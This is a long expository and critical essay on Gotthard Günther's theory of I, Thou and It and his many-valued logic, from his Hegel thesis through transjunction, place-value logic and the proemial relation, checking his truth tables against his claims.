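# Gotthard Günther's theory of I, Thou and It and distributed subjectivity

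## Why Günther thought classical logic leaves out the other person (1933 to 1956)

Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) was a German philosopher who worked on Hegel, formal logic and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main contribution is a theory about subjects, or beings with an inner life. Each person knows one subject from inside, in the act of thinking, which Günther called the I. Every other subject is a Thou, which the person encounters as a body that moves and talks, and credits with an inner life without ever observing it. The It is the world of impersonal objects, as distinct from both I and Thou. Günther held that subjectivity exists only as divided among many subjects, not as one universal subject, and that ordinary logic, with its two values "true" and "false", cannot express this division. He therefore wanted a logic with more values.

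Günther came from Arnsdorf in Silesia and studied philosophy, Sanskrit and Chinese. His thesis on Hegel appeared in 1933, the year his Jewish wife, Marie Günther-Hendel, left Germany. According to the biography in Kaehr (2003), *Cyberphilosophy*, he followed her in 1938 and reached the United States in 1940 by way of South Africa. He taught at Colby College in Maine, became a US citizen in 1948, and began writing for science fiction magazines after he met the editor John W. Campbell. From 1961 to 1972 he was a research professor at the Biological Computer Laboratory, part of the University of Illinois's department of electrical engineering. A group at the FU Berlin put his main work, Günther (1959), *Idee und Grundriß einer nicht-Aristotelischen Logik*, on its programme for the winter of 2025/26.

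Günther used formulas in his work, but he was not a mathematician. In 1954 he wrote to Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, that he was a historian and metaphysician by training who wanted to interpret modern logic and had no ambition to do it better (Günther and Gödel, 2004).

### Two values, or more

A two-valued logic gives every statement exactly one of two values, true (T) or false (F). It defines the words that join statements by the way the values combine:

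| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T |
| F | T | F | T |
| F | F | F | F |

"Not" turns T into F and F into T. A many-valued logic has three or more values, so its truth tables are larger. With three values, a table for two statements needs nine rows.

In *Das Problem einer trans-klassischen Logik*, Günther mentions two reasons logicians had for adding values beyond true and false. One was the problem of possibility and necessity. The other was the ninth chapter of Aristotle's *On Interpretation*, which asks whether a statement about a sea battle tomorrow is already true or false today. A third value, "not yet settled", suits that case well. Günther instead wanted the extra values to mark levels of "reflection", a word he took from Hegel.

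Günther also used the word "logic" loosely. Lorenz points out in *Tertium Datur* that Günther's "logic" has less to do with rules of inference than with what people mean by the logic of research or the logic of the cultural sciences. Günther called his project a "logic of mediation" in 1933, and a "non-Aristotelian" or "trans-classical" logic from 1953. Lorenz finds one basic idea throughout the project, and many sudden leaps in the arguments.

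### What he took from the idealists

Günther's 1933 thesis, *Grundzüge einer neuen Theorie des Denkens in Hegels Logik* (web edition, Günther 2008), set out to treat Hegel's attempt at a logic of the humanities purely as logic. According to the philosopher Oskar Becker (1963), the basic idea behind Günther's later work is that the problems raised by German idealism call for a new formal logic.

The problems concern subject and object, the thinker and what is thought about. Reflection, in Hegel's sense, is thought that takes something as its object, and that object can be the thought itself. A stone is entirely what it is, but an I that thinks about itself is both the one thinking and the one thought about, so it never quite coincides with itself. Günther (1957), in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines"), explains the difference through error, since thoughts can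 be false but things cannot. He also borrows Hegel's remark that the I is simply thinking, imagined as a thing. The stone and the I are therefore identical with themselves in different ways. Günther thought that everyone feels this difference, but that two-valued logic has only one notion of identity to cover both.

Günther's most important borrowing here is from Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Hegel's older contemporary, whom he quotes in a footnote as saying that the concept of the Thou arises by uniting the It and the I. Another person is an It insofar as we meet them as a body among other bodies, and an I insofar as we grant that body the same inwardness we find in ourselves. For Fichte, the I is a synthesis of the I with itself and needs no It. If Fichte is right, the Thou is a compound, which is hard to place in a scheme that offers only "I" and "not I".

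### The mirror

Günther argued that philosophers since the Greeks have divided the world into being and thinking, so that everything belongs to exactly one of the two. He then applied this division to the truth values. "True", the positive value, stands for being, and "false", the negative value, stands for reflection, the thinking subject. On this reading, "the stone is grey" places a property in the stone, while the "not" in "the stone is not grey" places nothing there, because negation is an act that remains in the thinker.

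The argument proper turns on what negation does to the table. Take the column for "and" and swap T and F everywhere, under p and q as well as in the result. The row T, F, F becomes F, T, T, and the row F, F, F becomes T, T, T. Carry this through and the column for "or" comes out. In symbols, with ~ for "not" and ∨ for "or":

~(p & q) ≡ ~p ∨ ~q

Since p ≡ ~~p also holds, a second swap restores the original. So negation pairs every positive statement with a negative one and turns "and" into "or" while preserving their structure. Two systems related like this are isomorphic, meaning each is an exact map of the other.

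Günther concluded that in classical logic the world of objects and the subject's inner world are mirror images, related as left is to right, with nothing in between. This scheme contains only object in general and subject in general, so it has no place for the other person. The Thou either counts as subject and coincides with the I, because there is no second kind of subject, or counts as "not I" and is classed as an object. People do distinguish themselves from others, but on this view the distinction is a fact of experience with no basis in logic. Günther thought this had practical consequences, because if subjectivity is the same everywhere, one need only look deeply enough into oneself to know everybody else. He called this the attitude of all utopians, who read in their own hearts the rules by which other people ought to behave.

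The symmetry is real, but nothing in the calculus requires Günther's own reading of it. "Paris is in Spain" is false because of where Paris is, not because of any thinking subject. The same symmetry holds for electrical switches, which involve no subject. Two switches in series pass a current only if both are closed. Swapping "closed" with "open" and "current" with "no current" gives the rule for two switches in parallel.

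A second, less obvious difficulty arises when Günther extends the mirror from whole statements to predicate logic, the part that deals with "all" and "some". He restricts the domain to a single individual, with object in general on one side and subject in general on the other. The extension works because "all" and "some" amount to the same thing when there is only one individual. But this makes the oneness of the subject a premise, so it can hardly count as a discovery. Ordinary predicate logic allows a domain of eight billion people and can be used to state that two of them are different.

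Günther calls p ≡ ~~p the law of excluded middle, but it is the law of double negation. Excluded middle is p ∨ ~p. Both hold in two-valued logic, so the mislabeling does no harm there, but it hides a difference that matters in the case he cares about, where there is a third value. If a middle value is added between true and false, "not" can swap true and false and leave the middle value unchanged, while "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. Double negation still holds, and so does the mirror symmetry between "and" and "or", but p ∨ ~p now takes the middle value whenever p does. The symmetry is therefore compatible with a third value and cannot be what excludes it.

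The slip is odd, because Günther had written to Gödel about this law and proposed two versions of it, one general and one narrower. Gödel replied that the two were equivalent, at least within number theory. He added that a different version holds in intuitionistic mathematics, which accepts only constructive proofs. In that version, p and ~p cannot both be false.

Günther had a better objection that still stands and does not require anyone to believe that falsehood is the thinking subject. Frank (1968) summarised it well in a review of the 1959 book. Classical logic takes a true sentence to be valid for every object it covers and also for every subject who thinks it. Günther regarded the second kind of validity as a separate problem that the tradition had overlooked. To support this objection, he needed a case in which something changes between one thinker and the next even though both think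 correctly.

### Brussels and the parallax

In 1953, at the Eleventh International Congress of Philosophy in Brussels, Günther publicly claimed for the first time that the contrast between I and Thou matters to a logical calculus, and he tied the claim to many-valued logic. He gave this date himself in the 1963 preface to the second edition of his book on machines, where he also complained that people still contradicted him and pointed to a review by the philosopher Hermann Schmitz.

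*The Logical Parallax* (Günther, 2005; the year is that of a web edition) is the popular version of the argument, published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in November 1953. It begins with a puzzle. Human thinking seems to be two-valued, since anyone who tries to think in a seven-valued logic will fail, and even choosing between a two-valued system and a rival is a yes-or-no choice. Yet calculi with three, four or any number of values exist. As far as the symbols are concerned, the number two is arbitrary, and insisting on it would be like demanding that people stop counting at 365 because a year has that many days.

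Günther accepted both facts but rejected the two parties' shared premise that the systems are rival ways of thinking. People had reasoned in two values for thousands of years before George Boole put the practice into symbols in 1854, so the two-valued calculus describes an existing practice. Logicians had no many-valued practice to write down. They reached the many-valued calculi by generalising the two-valued formulas, which left open what, if anything, the new formulas described. Günther answered that they describe the shift from one thinker to another.

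His example is the idea of the universe. When Günther thinks of the universe, the idea takes in everything, including all of Albert Einstein's thoughts, except the thinking that produces the idea. When Einstein does the same, Günther's thoughts are inside and Einstein's own thinking is outside. Write U for the universe as such, U_S for my idea of it and U_O for the other person's. Each thinker claims to have got it right:

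U = U_S and U = U_O

This should imply that U_S = U_O, but that equation is false because the two ideas differ in content. A similar effect in astronomy is parallax, in which two observers see the same star in slightly different directions and can calculate its true position only from what both see.

To express the shift, Günther put a third value between true and false, the "displacement value", here D. It helps to think of "and" as an order of precedence. In the ordinary table F beats T, so one false part makes the whole false. With three values there are six possible orders, and three of them keep F ahead of T: F, D, T; then F, T, D; and D, F, T. These are Günther's three versions of "and", one for the universe in general, one for my view of it and one for anybody else's. As long as only T and F occur, all three agree with the ordinary "and". To get from one to another he split negation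 into two half-steps, the first swapping T with D and the second D with F. Using the first half-step, for instance,

p &ₐ q ≡ ~(~p &ᵦ ~q)

which translates between the general standpoint and mine. Günther insisted that this was no new logic. Everybody goes on thinking in two values, and the third serves only to convert one person's view into another's. (He also suggested that calculi with more values might measure the distance between human and animal intelligence, and even the rational structure of crystals.)

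The formulas are correct, but their connection with Einstein is much looser. Günther's test sentence is "I and the universe exist", which means one thing when he says it and another when Einstein does. A two-valued logician will first settle who is speaking and will then have two different statements, both true. The essay gives no sentence that has the value D and no rule for deciding when one should. But settling who is speaking means describing both men from outside, as two people in the world, and that description leaves out which of them is me. This is a real gap, roughly the one between I and Thou, though a truth value may not be the right way to fill it.

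In a letter to Gödel on 23 May 1954, Günther made the same complaint more broadly. He wrote that the classical tradition disregards the thinking subject, since it takes truth to be agreement with the object and excludes everything subjective. But Kant had argued that things in themselves cannot be objects of consciousness, and Werner Heisenberg that a completely isolated object has no describable properties. If so, Günther argued, logic has two themes, the object and the process of reflecting on it, and current logic confuses them. In the foreword to *Beiträge zur Grundlegung einer operationsfähigen Dialektik*, Günther (1976) still held that human beings think in two values, and that going further means relying on calculation instead of what seems evident.

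### What cybernetics added

In the winter of 1955/56 Günther gave a lecture in Hamburg and then repeated it to a cybernetics circle in Stuttgart. The lecture, which grew into his 1957 book, contained a new argument against the single division between being and thinking. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* of 1948 gave the field its name, had written, "Information is information, not matter or energy." Günther added that information is not mind or subjectivity either.

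His grounds for the addition were technical. Memory, learning and the pursuit of goals had always counted as inward only because they were clearly not things. Engineers were now building mechanisms that could perform some of these functions, and Günther argued that whatever a mechanism can repeat was never truly inward. He held that something still remains on the subject's side, and supported this with an argument from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Other people may convince me that what I saw was an illusion or a dream, but no evidence could convince me that nobody was having the experience.

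Günther thus divided the old subject into a process that anyone can build and inspect, and an inwardness that no model can capture. He left the object as it was, and held that two-valued logic remained fully valid for statements purely about objects.

Wiener's sentence only weakly supports Günther's claim that information is a third basic component of reality. Wiener was telling materialists to admit that information is neither matter nor energy, and Günther took the further step of giving it a realm of its own. The shape of a vase is also neither matter nor energy, yet few people would call shape a basic component of reality. For the argument about persons, however, the useful part is that Günther split the subject into process and inwardness. Object and subject allow only one pairing, but object, process and inwardness allow three, and Günther assigned one each to the It, the I and the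 Thou.

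## The 1957 argument for I, Thou and It in a three-valued logic

In Günther's 1957 book, each of these three pairings is a kind of identity, a way for something to be one with itself, and each leaves out the remaining component. He used the word "subject" only for the inwardness.

| Pair | Günther's name for it | What it describes | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| object and process | identity of being | It | subject |
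| process and subject | identity of reflection | I | object |
| object and subject | transcendental identity | Thou | process |

A thing is an object plus whatever process a mechanism could carry out in it, with no inwardness. The I consists of inwardness and its own thinking, and everything else is "not I" to it. When Anna meets Ben, he is a Thou to her, an object plus a subject, much as Fichte had said. She never has access to his thinking. She can think about what Ben thinks, but then the thinking is hers. In Günther's words, the Thou remains forever the "thought I". Günther allowed the idea of the Thou to extend as far as one likes, to animals and even to plants.

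Günther believed that everyone already relies on all three identities. Anna knows that she is not a thing, that she is not Ben, and that Ben sets himself apart from things just as she does. Günther complained that even Kant wrote of the thing in itself and the I in itself as if "in itself" meant the same both times.

Günther called the inwardness that Anna cannot reach in Ben "introscendence". Philosophers call a thing transcendent if it lies outside the mind and beyond its reach. Introscendence is the same remoteness in the inward direction. However much of a mind somebody describes or builds, the subject whose mind it is lies further in. Günther argued that introspection and empathy do not help, because both start from one's own feelings. Two people can reach a binding understanding of each other only through something in the world that is equally familiar and equally foreign to both.

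The scheme is neat, but it uses "process" in two senses. The process in the It is public, since engineers can build it and all subjects possess it in the same way. The process missing from the Thou is thinking as somebody lives through it, which is private. Anna can watch Ben do a long division on paper, so in the public sense his process is as open to her as a calculating machine's. In the private sense it is closed to her, but nobody has shown that the machine has such a process at all. Günther had already noticed the ambiguity. In *Seele und Maschine*, first published in 1955, Günther (2004) gave "reflection" three meanings: the physical image in a mirror, the thought, and thinking itself as process, subject or "soul", but he did not keep them separate in the 1957 argument.

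### Three values and a circle

Günther next assigned a logical value to each component: Ir (irreflexivity) to the object, R (simple reflection) to the process, and D (double reflection) to the subject. He assigned D to the subject because he held that we know subjectivity only as reflection on the contrast between a thing and the thought of it. For example, a stone is an object, seeing it is a process, and noticing that the seeing differs from the stone is double reflection. On his reading, classical logic has only Ir ("true") and R ("false"), and cannot express the difference between R and D.

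Any two of the three values form a small two-valued logic with its own "and" and "or". The value nearer to the object plays the part of "true". Günther built a three-valued function, written Δ, by taking "and" from the pair Ir/R, "and" from the pair R/D, and "or" from the pair Ir/D. Because the values stand for the components, each pair of values also belongs to one of the three identities:

| p | q | p Δ q | It (Ir/R) | I (R/D) | Thou (Ir/D) |
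|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ir | Ir | Ir | Ir | | Ir |
| Ir | R | R | R | | |
| Ir | D | Ir | | | Ir |
| R | Ir | R | R | | |
| R | R | R | R | R | |
| R | D | D | | D | |
| D | Ir | Ir | | | Ir |
| D | R | D | | D | |
| D | D | D | | D | D |

The function works like rock, paper, scissors. R beats Ir, D beats R, and Ir beats D. Günther warned readers not to expect D to beat Ir as well. He also gave a twin function, ∇, that reverses all three results.

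The circle mattered to Günther because he thought classical logic ranks the object above the thought about it. In the circle nothing ranks highest, so thought no longer permanently depends on its object. He connected this with Hegel's description of reflection as circular, and took it to mean that I, Thou and It are equals.

The classical ranking is hard to find in the classical truth tables. When one statement is T and the other is F, "and" gives F and "or" gives T, and Günther's mirror argument depended on this balance. He also appealed to "if ... then", where a true statement implies only true ones but a false statement implies both true and false ones. Hermann Schmitz, the reviewer whom Günther later complained about, attacked the 1959 book's use of this idea. He argued that Günther slides from "false" to "negative". A false statement does imply every other statement, but a negative statement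 may well be true. If every negative statement implied its positive counterpart, one could prove anything.

### The missing rows

Günther then asked how much of Δ the two personal systems can supply without the It. Cover the It column in the table and read down. The results that remain are

Ir, –, Ir, –, R, D, Ir, D, D

The two gaps are the rows where one value is Ir and the other is R, and Δ is R in both. Günther concluded that some reflection belongs to neither the I nor the Thou and can be held only by the It.

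Günther regarded the third kind of reflection as a remainder that thought cannot absorb and that people can deal with only by acting on the world. This let him treat the machine as an analogy of consciousness. He did not mean that stones have souls, as in animism, which treats the soul in things as having been there from the start. The German idealists had moved that soul to the end of history, when an absolute mind would come to itself.

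Günther also reached this conclusion by a second argument. I and Thou stand in what he called an exchange relation. Anna is the I for herself and the Thou for Ben, and Ben is the I for himself and the Thou for Anna. The I is the system R/D and the Thou is the system Ir/D, so they differ only in whether they contain R or Ir. Anna's thinking is a living process for her and a fact about the world for Ben. Günther argued that if I and Thou can trade places, R and Ir must be able to as well, so objective being must be able to occur both as irreflexivity and as reflection.

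The argument is weakest in its step from persons to things. The exchange shows that a single event, Anna's thinking, has two descriptions depending on who gives them. It does not follow that a stone has two descriptions, because a stone cannot describe itself.

### Messages between minds

A further argument came from communication engineering. Engineers measure the information in a message by the number of two-way choices it takes to pick that message out. Picking one signal out of eight takes three choices, since log₂ 8 = 3. (Günther called the unit a hartley, but the usual name for it today is the bit.) Nobody can make such a measurement inside a mind, so a measurable message must at some point leave the mind. Günther drew the route as

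reflective process in the sender → objective symbols → reflective process in the receiver

Thinking turns into ink or sound at one end and back into thinking at the other, and the measurement applies only to the ink or sound in between. Günther took this sequence as independent support for his table, because in it reflection passes into irreflexivity and back.

Günther was arguing against an older account of how separate minds can meet. If communication is purely spiritual, it needs a spiritual place to happen in, so philosophers proposed a universal subject that contains all individual subjects. Günther called this mythology. In his view, I and Thou have in common that both exist in the world. The dead no longer share that world with us, so we can no longer meet them there, and he pointed out that the German word *verschieden* means both "deceased" and "different".

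The argument works well against the universal subject, because paper and air are enough to connect Anna with Ben without a mind that contains them both. But as support for reflection in the It, the argument fails on Günther's own terms, because he marked the middle stretch as irreflexive. A letter can carry Anna's thought to Ben without thinking. The argument requires only that objects can hold a pattern and that somebody at the other end can read it. In the vocabulary of the 1955 essay, this is reflection in the sense of the mirror image, but the conclusion is interesting only if "reflection" means something closer to thinking.

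### Why nobody can think all three values at once

Δ as a whole, with all three values, was Günther's version of what Hegel called total reflection, or the absolute. Günther agreed with the modern logicians that there is no one to think it. The I, the Thou and the It are all parts of what the system describes, so none of them can be the subject who describes it.

Hegel's answer was an absolute subject that is I, Thou and It at once. Günther replied that a logic would need a fourth value to express this identity. Explaining in what sense the fourth value is identical with Ir would take a fifth, and so on without end. He concluded, in the 1957 form of his claim of distributed subjectivity, that every subject thinks in two values and always will, and that inwardness exists only as divided between I and Thou.

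Neither half of the argument is conclusive. A diarist appears in her own diary and is still its author, so someone who is part of a description can also be the one who gives it. Günther would reply that the woman in the diary is only the "thought I", while the woman writing it is the thinking I. That is a fair reply, but it repeats the point about the Thou without proving it from the table. The regress depends on the assumption that an identity must take the form of a new truth value, but logicians normally express identity by a sentence, "a = b", which is true or false like any other.

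Günther was not always firm about this. In an appendix in the 1963 edition, he came close to the doctrine that he calls mythology in the main text. He was answering the objection that a robot cannot think by means of its builder's I, since that I belongs to somebody else. He replied that all I's are ontologically identical, unless the metaphysicians of all ages have lied, and that the distinction between one's own and another's suits toothbrushes better. He added that readers unmoved by metaphysics need not believe this.

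### Checking the table

The checks that follow are neither Günther's nor his reviewers', and they need nothing beyond his table.

Each of the three pairs of values can take either "and" or "or", which gives Günther's 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. Six of them put the three values in a straight order of precedence, the same six orders that were available in his 1953 essay. The other two, Δ and ∇, put them in a circle. Günther therefore chose the circle, for reasons that came from Hegel, and its existence is no evidence that I, Thou and It are equals.

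The choice also has a price. With an ordinary "and", it makes no difference how one brackets three statements. With Δ it does:

(Ir Δ R) Δ D = R Δ D = D

Ir Δ (R Δ D) = Ir Δ D = Ir

Whenever all three values occur, the result is the value left outside the brackets. So "p Δ q Δ r" has no definite meaning without brackets, which is awkward for a function that is supposed to express how three things belong together.

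Covering either of the other columns instead of the It column also leaves gaps. Without the I column, the rows with R and D are empty, and without the Thou column, the rows with Ir and D are empty. Three values form three pairs, so any two columns leave out one pair. The table alone therefore gives no reason to single out the It. The reason comes from the column labels, which come from the three identities, where Günther had already put process into the It by definition.

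The twin function ∇ is a bigger problem, because its two missing rows have the value Ir, not R. Read the same way, they would show only that something irreflexive exists outside the I and the Thou, which nobody doubts. Günther carried out the argument only for Δ and said he did so to save space.

The choice between the twin functions Δ and ∇ is not neutral either, because exchanging I and Thou turns one into the other. Exchanging the two persons means swapping R with Ir throughout the table of Δ. The I column becomes a Thou column and vice versa, the entries in the missing rows change from R to Ir, and the whole function becomes ∇. So if Anna reads the table and finds reflection in the It, Ben can read it with the roles exchanged and find none. Günther might have welcomed this, since he held that one can interpret the It either way. But then the table lets people describe objects as reflecting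 without showing that any object does.

### Whether the difference needs a third value

Another objection is that truth values may have nothing to do with persons. Schmitz thought it right to take the gulf between I and Thou seriously, as Sartre had recently done, but saw no compelling reason to connect it with the number of values in a logic. Only sentences have truth values, but in the 1959 book Günther applied the term to colour words, to being and thinking, and to object and reflection. He also wrote "subject ⊃ object", although "⊃" ("if ... then") makes sense only between sentences.

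The same complaint applies to the 1957 table, since Günther proposed to read p and q as statements. An obvious way is to give "there is a stone" the value Ir, "I see a stone" the value R, and "I notice that my seeing is not the stone" the value D. Δ then combines the first and third into a statement with the value Ir, as if the noticing had dropped out, and the book gives no reason why it should.

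Schmitz wanted to keep two values until a contradiction, or faithfulness to what we experience, forces us to give them up. As a test case, he imagined a world containing things so indefinite that it is not settled whether O is the same thing as P. O is then neither the same as P nor different from P, which is a contradiction if "different" means "not the same". A third value would remove the contradiction, but so would treating "different" as a basic term, which Schmitz preferred. He still ended his review by granting that Günther's question deserved to be taken seriously.

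The difference between I and Thou does not seem to require a third truth value. "I" and "you" are indexicals, words whose reference changes with the speaker. Let (Anna, Ben) be the situation in which Anna speaks to Ben. "I am in pain" is true at (Anna, Ben) if Anna is in pain, and true at (Ben, Anna) if Ben is. In each situation the sentence is either true or false, and reversing the pair gives Günther's exchange relation. Two values can also represent unequal access. Let K_Anna p mean that Anna knows p, and K_Ben p that Ben knows it. If p is "Anna is in pain", K_Anna p can be true while K_Ben p is false. Two values and a label for each person can therefore represent a plurality of subjects, their exchange, and one subject knowing what the other does not.

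Günther's best reply, which his Einstein example already supported, is that a list of names is a view from outside, in which both Anna and Ben are Thou and neither is me. His extra values were meant to mark the place from which somebody judges, not to add another verdict. Kronthaler (2014) contrasts him with Jan Łukasiewicz, who put his extra values between true and false and so, in Kronthaler's view, remained classical in principle. Von Goldammer and Paul (2004), in *gotthard günther*, place Günther's third value beyond true and false, at the point from which somebody accepts or rejects a whole pair of alternatives. They insist that all the classical laws still hold within the domain of each pair. In their example, the pair is red or not red. A shopper who cares only about the price rejects that pair without proposing a third alternative.

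This makes better sense of the extra values than a third truth value does, but it also makes them very similar to the label (Anna, Ben), which marks the speaker's place without changing true and false. Günther's table is itself a view from outside, with I, Thou and It side by side in three columns. If such a view always omits which of them is me, so does his table. To improve on indexicals, a logic of places would need rules for moving between places beyond those that a change of speaker already supplies, and Δ contains none.

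## From three values to many subjects (1958 to 1979)

Günther's 1957 argument stopped at three values, and a fourth appeared only as the first step of an endless regress. This gave him one I, one Thou and one It. But Anna meets many people besides Ben, and she is a Thou to each of them. In *Metaphysik der Institution*, an undated manuscript from his estate, Günther held that an exact account of the relation between I and Thou needs more than three values. In *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations* (Günther, 2004), first published in 1962, he built his theory on calculi with any number of values.

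### A place for every pair

The larger calculi became useful to him through the idea of place value. In the number 33, the same figure means thirty in one place and three in the other. Günther treated the whole of two-valued logic like such a figure. As in 1957, any two values can serve as "true" and "false", so every pair of values is a place where the same logic can stand. A logic with n values has

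n(n − 1)/2

places, which makes three for three values, six for four and ten for five.

Negation in such a system can also move an operation from one pair of values to another. For example, replacing every R with D in the table for "and" on the pair Ir/R gives the table for "and" on the pair Ir/D. In ordinary logic, by contrast, swapping the values turns "and" into a different operation.

This gave Günther an answer to Łukasiewicz, who had written in 1930 that only the systems with three or infinitely many values could have any philosophical meaning. Günther agreed, as long as the extra values lie between true and false, because once one of them means "not yet settled", a fourth or fifth can hardly be more than a degree of probability. But if the values mark places, systems with four or five values are as meaningful as those with three.

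Günther illustrated the difference with a thought experiment by his colleague Heinz von Foerster. A box contains cubes with magnetised faces, and shaking it makes the cubes lock together into an elaborate structure. Günther treated each cube as a two-valued system, with its north pole either outside or inside. Shaking changes the cubes' positions but not their magnetisation. Similarly, one can spread truth over the fractions between 0 and 1, which gives probability, or leave truth unchanged and spread whole logics over many places.

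The places correspond to persons less closely than one might expect from the arithmetic. In 1957 the three places belonged to the It, the I and the Thou. A fourth value adds three more places and a fifth adds another four, but persons are added one at a time. In the 1962 essay Günther counted the places without assigning them to anybody.

### Refusing the choice

With a third value at hand, a function can do something that two values rule out. The table compares "and" and "or" on the pair Ir/R with the function that Günther called transjunction. (He now wrote P, N and 3 for the values, but the letters of 1957 make the comparison easier.)

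| p | q | and | or | transjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ir | Ir | Ir | Ir | Ir |
| Ir | R | R | Ir | D |
| R | Ir | R | Ir | D |
| R | R | R | R | R |

When p and q differ, "and" returns one of their two values and "or" returns the other. Transjunction returns D, which is neither. Günther called this rejection because it discards the choice between the two values, just as the shopper who cares only about the price ignores "red or not red".

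Günther took rejection to be the formal mark of subjectivity. One of his reasons was that attempts to describe the soul had always ended in a refusal. The Upanishads, ancient Indian religious texts, describe it only as "not this, not that", and he reported that the Algonquin defined a subject as "that which has cast itself adrift". A thought about a stone has content that is true or false, like any statement about stones, but the act of thinking it is not another fact about the stone.

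His other reason was that a subject can tell itself apart from its surroundings. Describing a system in a two-valued logic takes both values, so neither is left to mark what lies outside the system. A third value, which belongs to neither side of the description, can mark the boundary.

But the table contains no choice for anyone to refuse. If p is "Paris is in France" and q is "Rome is in Spain", p is true and q is false. The word "and" only determines the value of the compound. Unlike the shopper, who faces a real question with two answers, nobody has to pick between the two values. The output is also fixed, since the function always returns D for Ir and R. Günther pointed out that a rejecting function could use any further value the logic contains, but whoever writes the table chooses that value.

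Transjunction is not a new power of the calculus either, as Günther conceded. One can define it from "and", "or" and negation. He also gave a shorter formula, which turns out to use the two circular functions of 1957. Applied to all three pairs, transjunction (written T here) obeys

p T q = (p ∇ q) ∇ s(p Δ q)

where s moves each value one step along, from Ir to R, R to D and D to Ir. For Ir and R, the first bracket gives Ir. The second gives R, which s turns into D, and Ir ∇ D is D.

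Günther replied that it matters how one describes a thing, and that a definition in the old terms describes the subject as an object. He therefore added an operation for reading a column of results from bottom to top, which shortened his definitions. A shorter definition is more convenient, but it still defines the same function, so it is hard to see how it could turn an object into a subject.

### Fifteen patterns

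Three values already allow 19,683 different tables for two statements. To bring order into them, Günther dropped the values and asked only which rows of a table agree. "And" on Ir/R gives Ir, R, R, R, so the last three rows agree and the first stands apart. The negation of "and" gives R, Ir, Ir, Ir, which has the same pattern. The sixteen tables of two-valued logic therefore share eight patterns. Four rows can form fifteen in all:

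| Different values in the four rows | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 |

Of the fifteen patterns, the first eight are classical, and the other seven, which need at least three values, are transjunctional. A table with more values breaks up into four-row tables, one for each pair of values, so the same fifteen patterns recur however many values the logic has.

Günther assigned the seven new patterns to three aspects of subjectivity. Five of them reject the choice only in part, and he read these as thoughts, which accept their content and stand apart from it. He read the pattern of transjunction itself as a subject. The last pattern has four different results, so it rejects the choice in two ways, and he read it as self-awareness, or consciousness of being conscious. This pattern needs a fourth value, which was another reason to go beyond three.

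The count is correct, but it does not separate rejection from acceptance, because rejection depends on which values a function returns and the patterns leave that out. For example, the function with the results Ir, D, D, Ir returns D whenever p and q differ, so it rejects the choice just as transjunction does. Yet its results match and differ across the rows in the same way as those of "p if and only if q", a classical pattern. Günther noticed this function and set it aside because it only repeated that pattern.

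### Thinking and willing

None of this explains what divides an I from a Thou in life. In *Cognition and Volition* (short version 1971, full text 1979), Günther argued that the I appears as thinking and the Thou as will. When Anna attends to herself, she finds a self that she thinks about. When she meets Ben, she sees a body act and takes its actions to be the decisions of a will that is not hers.

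He qualified this at once. Anna also makes decisions, and Ben could not decide anything without thinking. Since I and Thou trade places whenever the observer changes, each person must both think and will. Günther concluded that the division between I and Thou recurs within each person as the division between thinking and willing.

Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether reason or the will comes first. Thomas Aquinas put reason above the will, and Duns Scotus held the opposite. Günther thought both sides were wrong to treat them as separate faculties. He saw them as one activity that looks different depending on how a living being relates to its surroundings.

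His example was Buridan's ass, which stands halfway between two equally attractive bundles of hay. If its surroundings determined everything it did, it would starve. Günther held that the world as a whole, animals included, is fully determined, so the ass does not escape causation. But when nothing outside the animal decides between the bundles, its own organisation has to. In thinking, the world determines what is the case, while the mind holds open the alternative of true and false. In willing, the alternative lies outside the animal, as two bundles, and the animal supplies the order by eating one.

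Very little is needed to satisfy this contrast, since a rule such as "if the bundles are equal, take the left one" would let the ass eat. The example also has no Thou. For most of the essay, Günther assumed a single subject in an otherwise lifeless universe. He called this a simplification, but in the manuscript he had described a solitary subject as a contradiction. Following Hegel, he argued there that an I can become aware of itself only by setting itself apart from another subject as well as from things. If so, the simplification removes something the ass would need in order to be a subject.

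The manuscript gives the will a more social role, which Günther took from the late work of the philosopher Friedrich Schelling. An I that has withdrawn into its own thoughts can know other people only as ideas, and it comes to want real contact with them, which is a matter of will. For Schelling, this search ends in God. Günther rejected that conclusion but kept the idea that the I reaches the Thou through the will.

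By the 1970s, "distributed subjectivity" covered two claims. Subjectivity is spread over I and Thou, with a common environment between them, and each person's own share is spread over a living body and its surroundings. The second claim is much harder to accept, because the ass's need for hay in order to choose it does not make the hay part of the chooser. Günther also concluded that nobody can point to subjectivity itself. He compared it to Elgar's *Enigma Variations*, where the composer gives the variations but never states the theme.

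### An exchange and an order

To connect thinking with willing, Günther introduced the proemial relation, which he named after the Greek word for a prelude. In "Anna sees Ben", the relator is "sees", and the relata are Anna and Ben. An ordinary exchange swaps the relata, so that R(x, y) becomes R(y, x). In the proemial relation the relator itself becomes a relatum, but one level higher:

Rᵢ₊₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) → Rᵢ₊₂(xᵢ₊₁, yᵢ₊₁)

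On the right, the old relator Rᵢ₊₁ has become xᵢ₊₁ or yᵢ₊₁. Günther's example is an atom, which is a relation between smaller particles and also one of the things a molecule relates.

Günther identified the subject with the relator and the object with the relatum. When Anna observes Ben, she ranks above him as the observer, and when he observes her, he ranks above her. The proemial relation includes this ranking as well as the exchange of places, whereas a plain exchange includes only the latter. Their equality therefore consists of two opposite rankings, neither of which is final.

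This describes the situation between two people well, but Günther claimed more. He held that ordinary logic can turn a whole relation into a relatum but has no theory of how the relator alone relates to a relatum. Yet "being married to is symmetric" is a statement about a relator that mentions no particular couple, and logicians have been able to express such statements since Gottlob Frege. The level numbers in Günther's notation also form a single order from lower to higher, so they don't show Anna and Ben ranking above each other at the same time, as he wanted. Günther admitted that he had described the new calculus only in the most abstract terms, and that nobody yet had a theory of subjectivity that could be turned into an algorithm.

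### Contextures and Leitgeb's universes

An editor's note to Günther's 1962 essay dates his word "contexture" to 1970. A contexture is a domain governed by its own two-valued logic, such as the standpoint of one subject. Within it, every statement is either true or false, and no reasoning that starts there leads out of it. The note also points to a flaw in the notation, which uses the same numerals for logical values and for the places the logics occupy.

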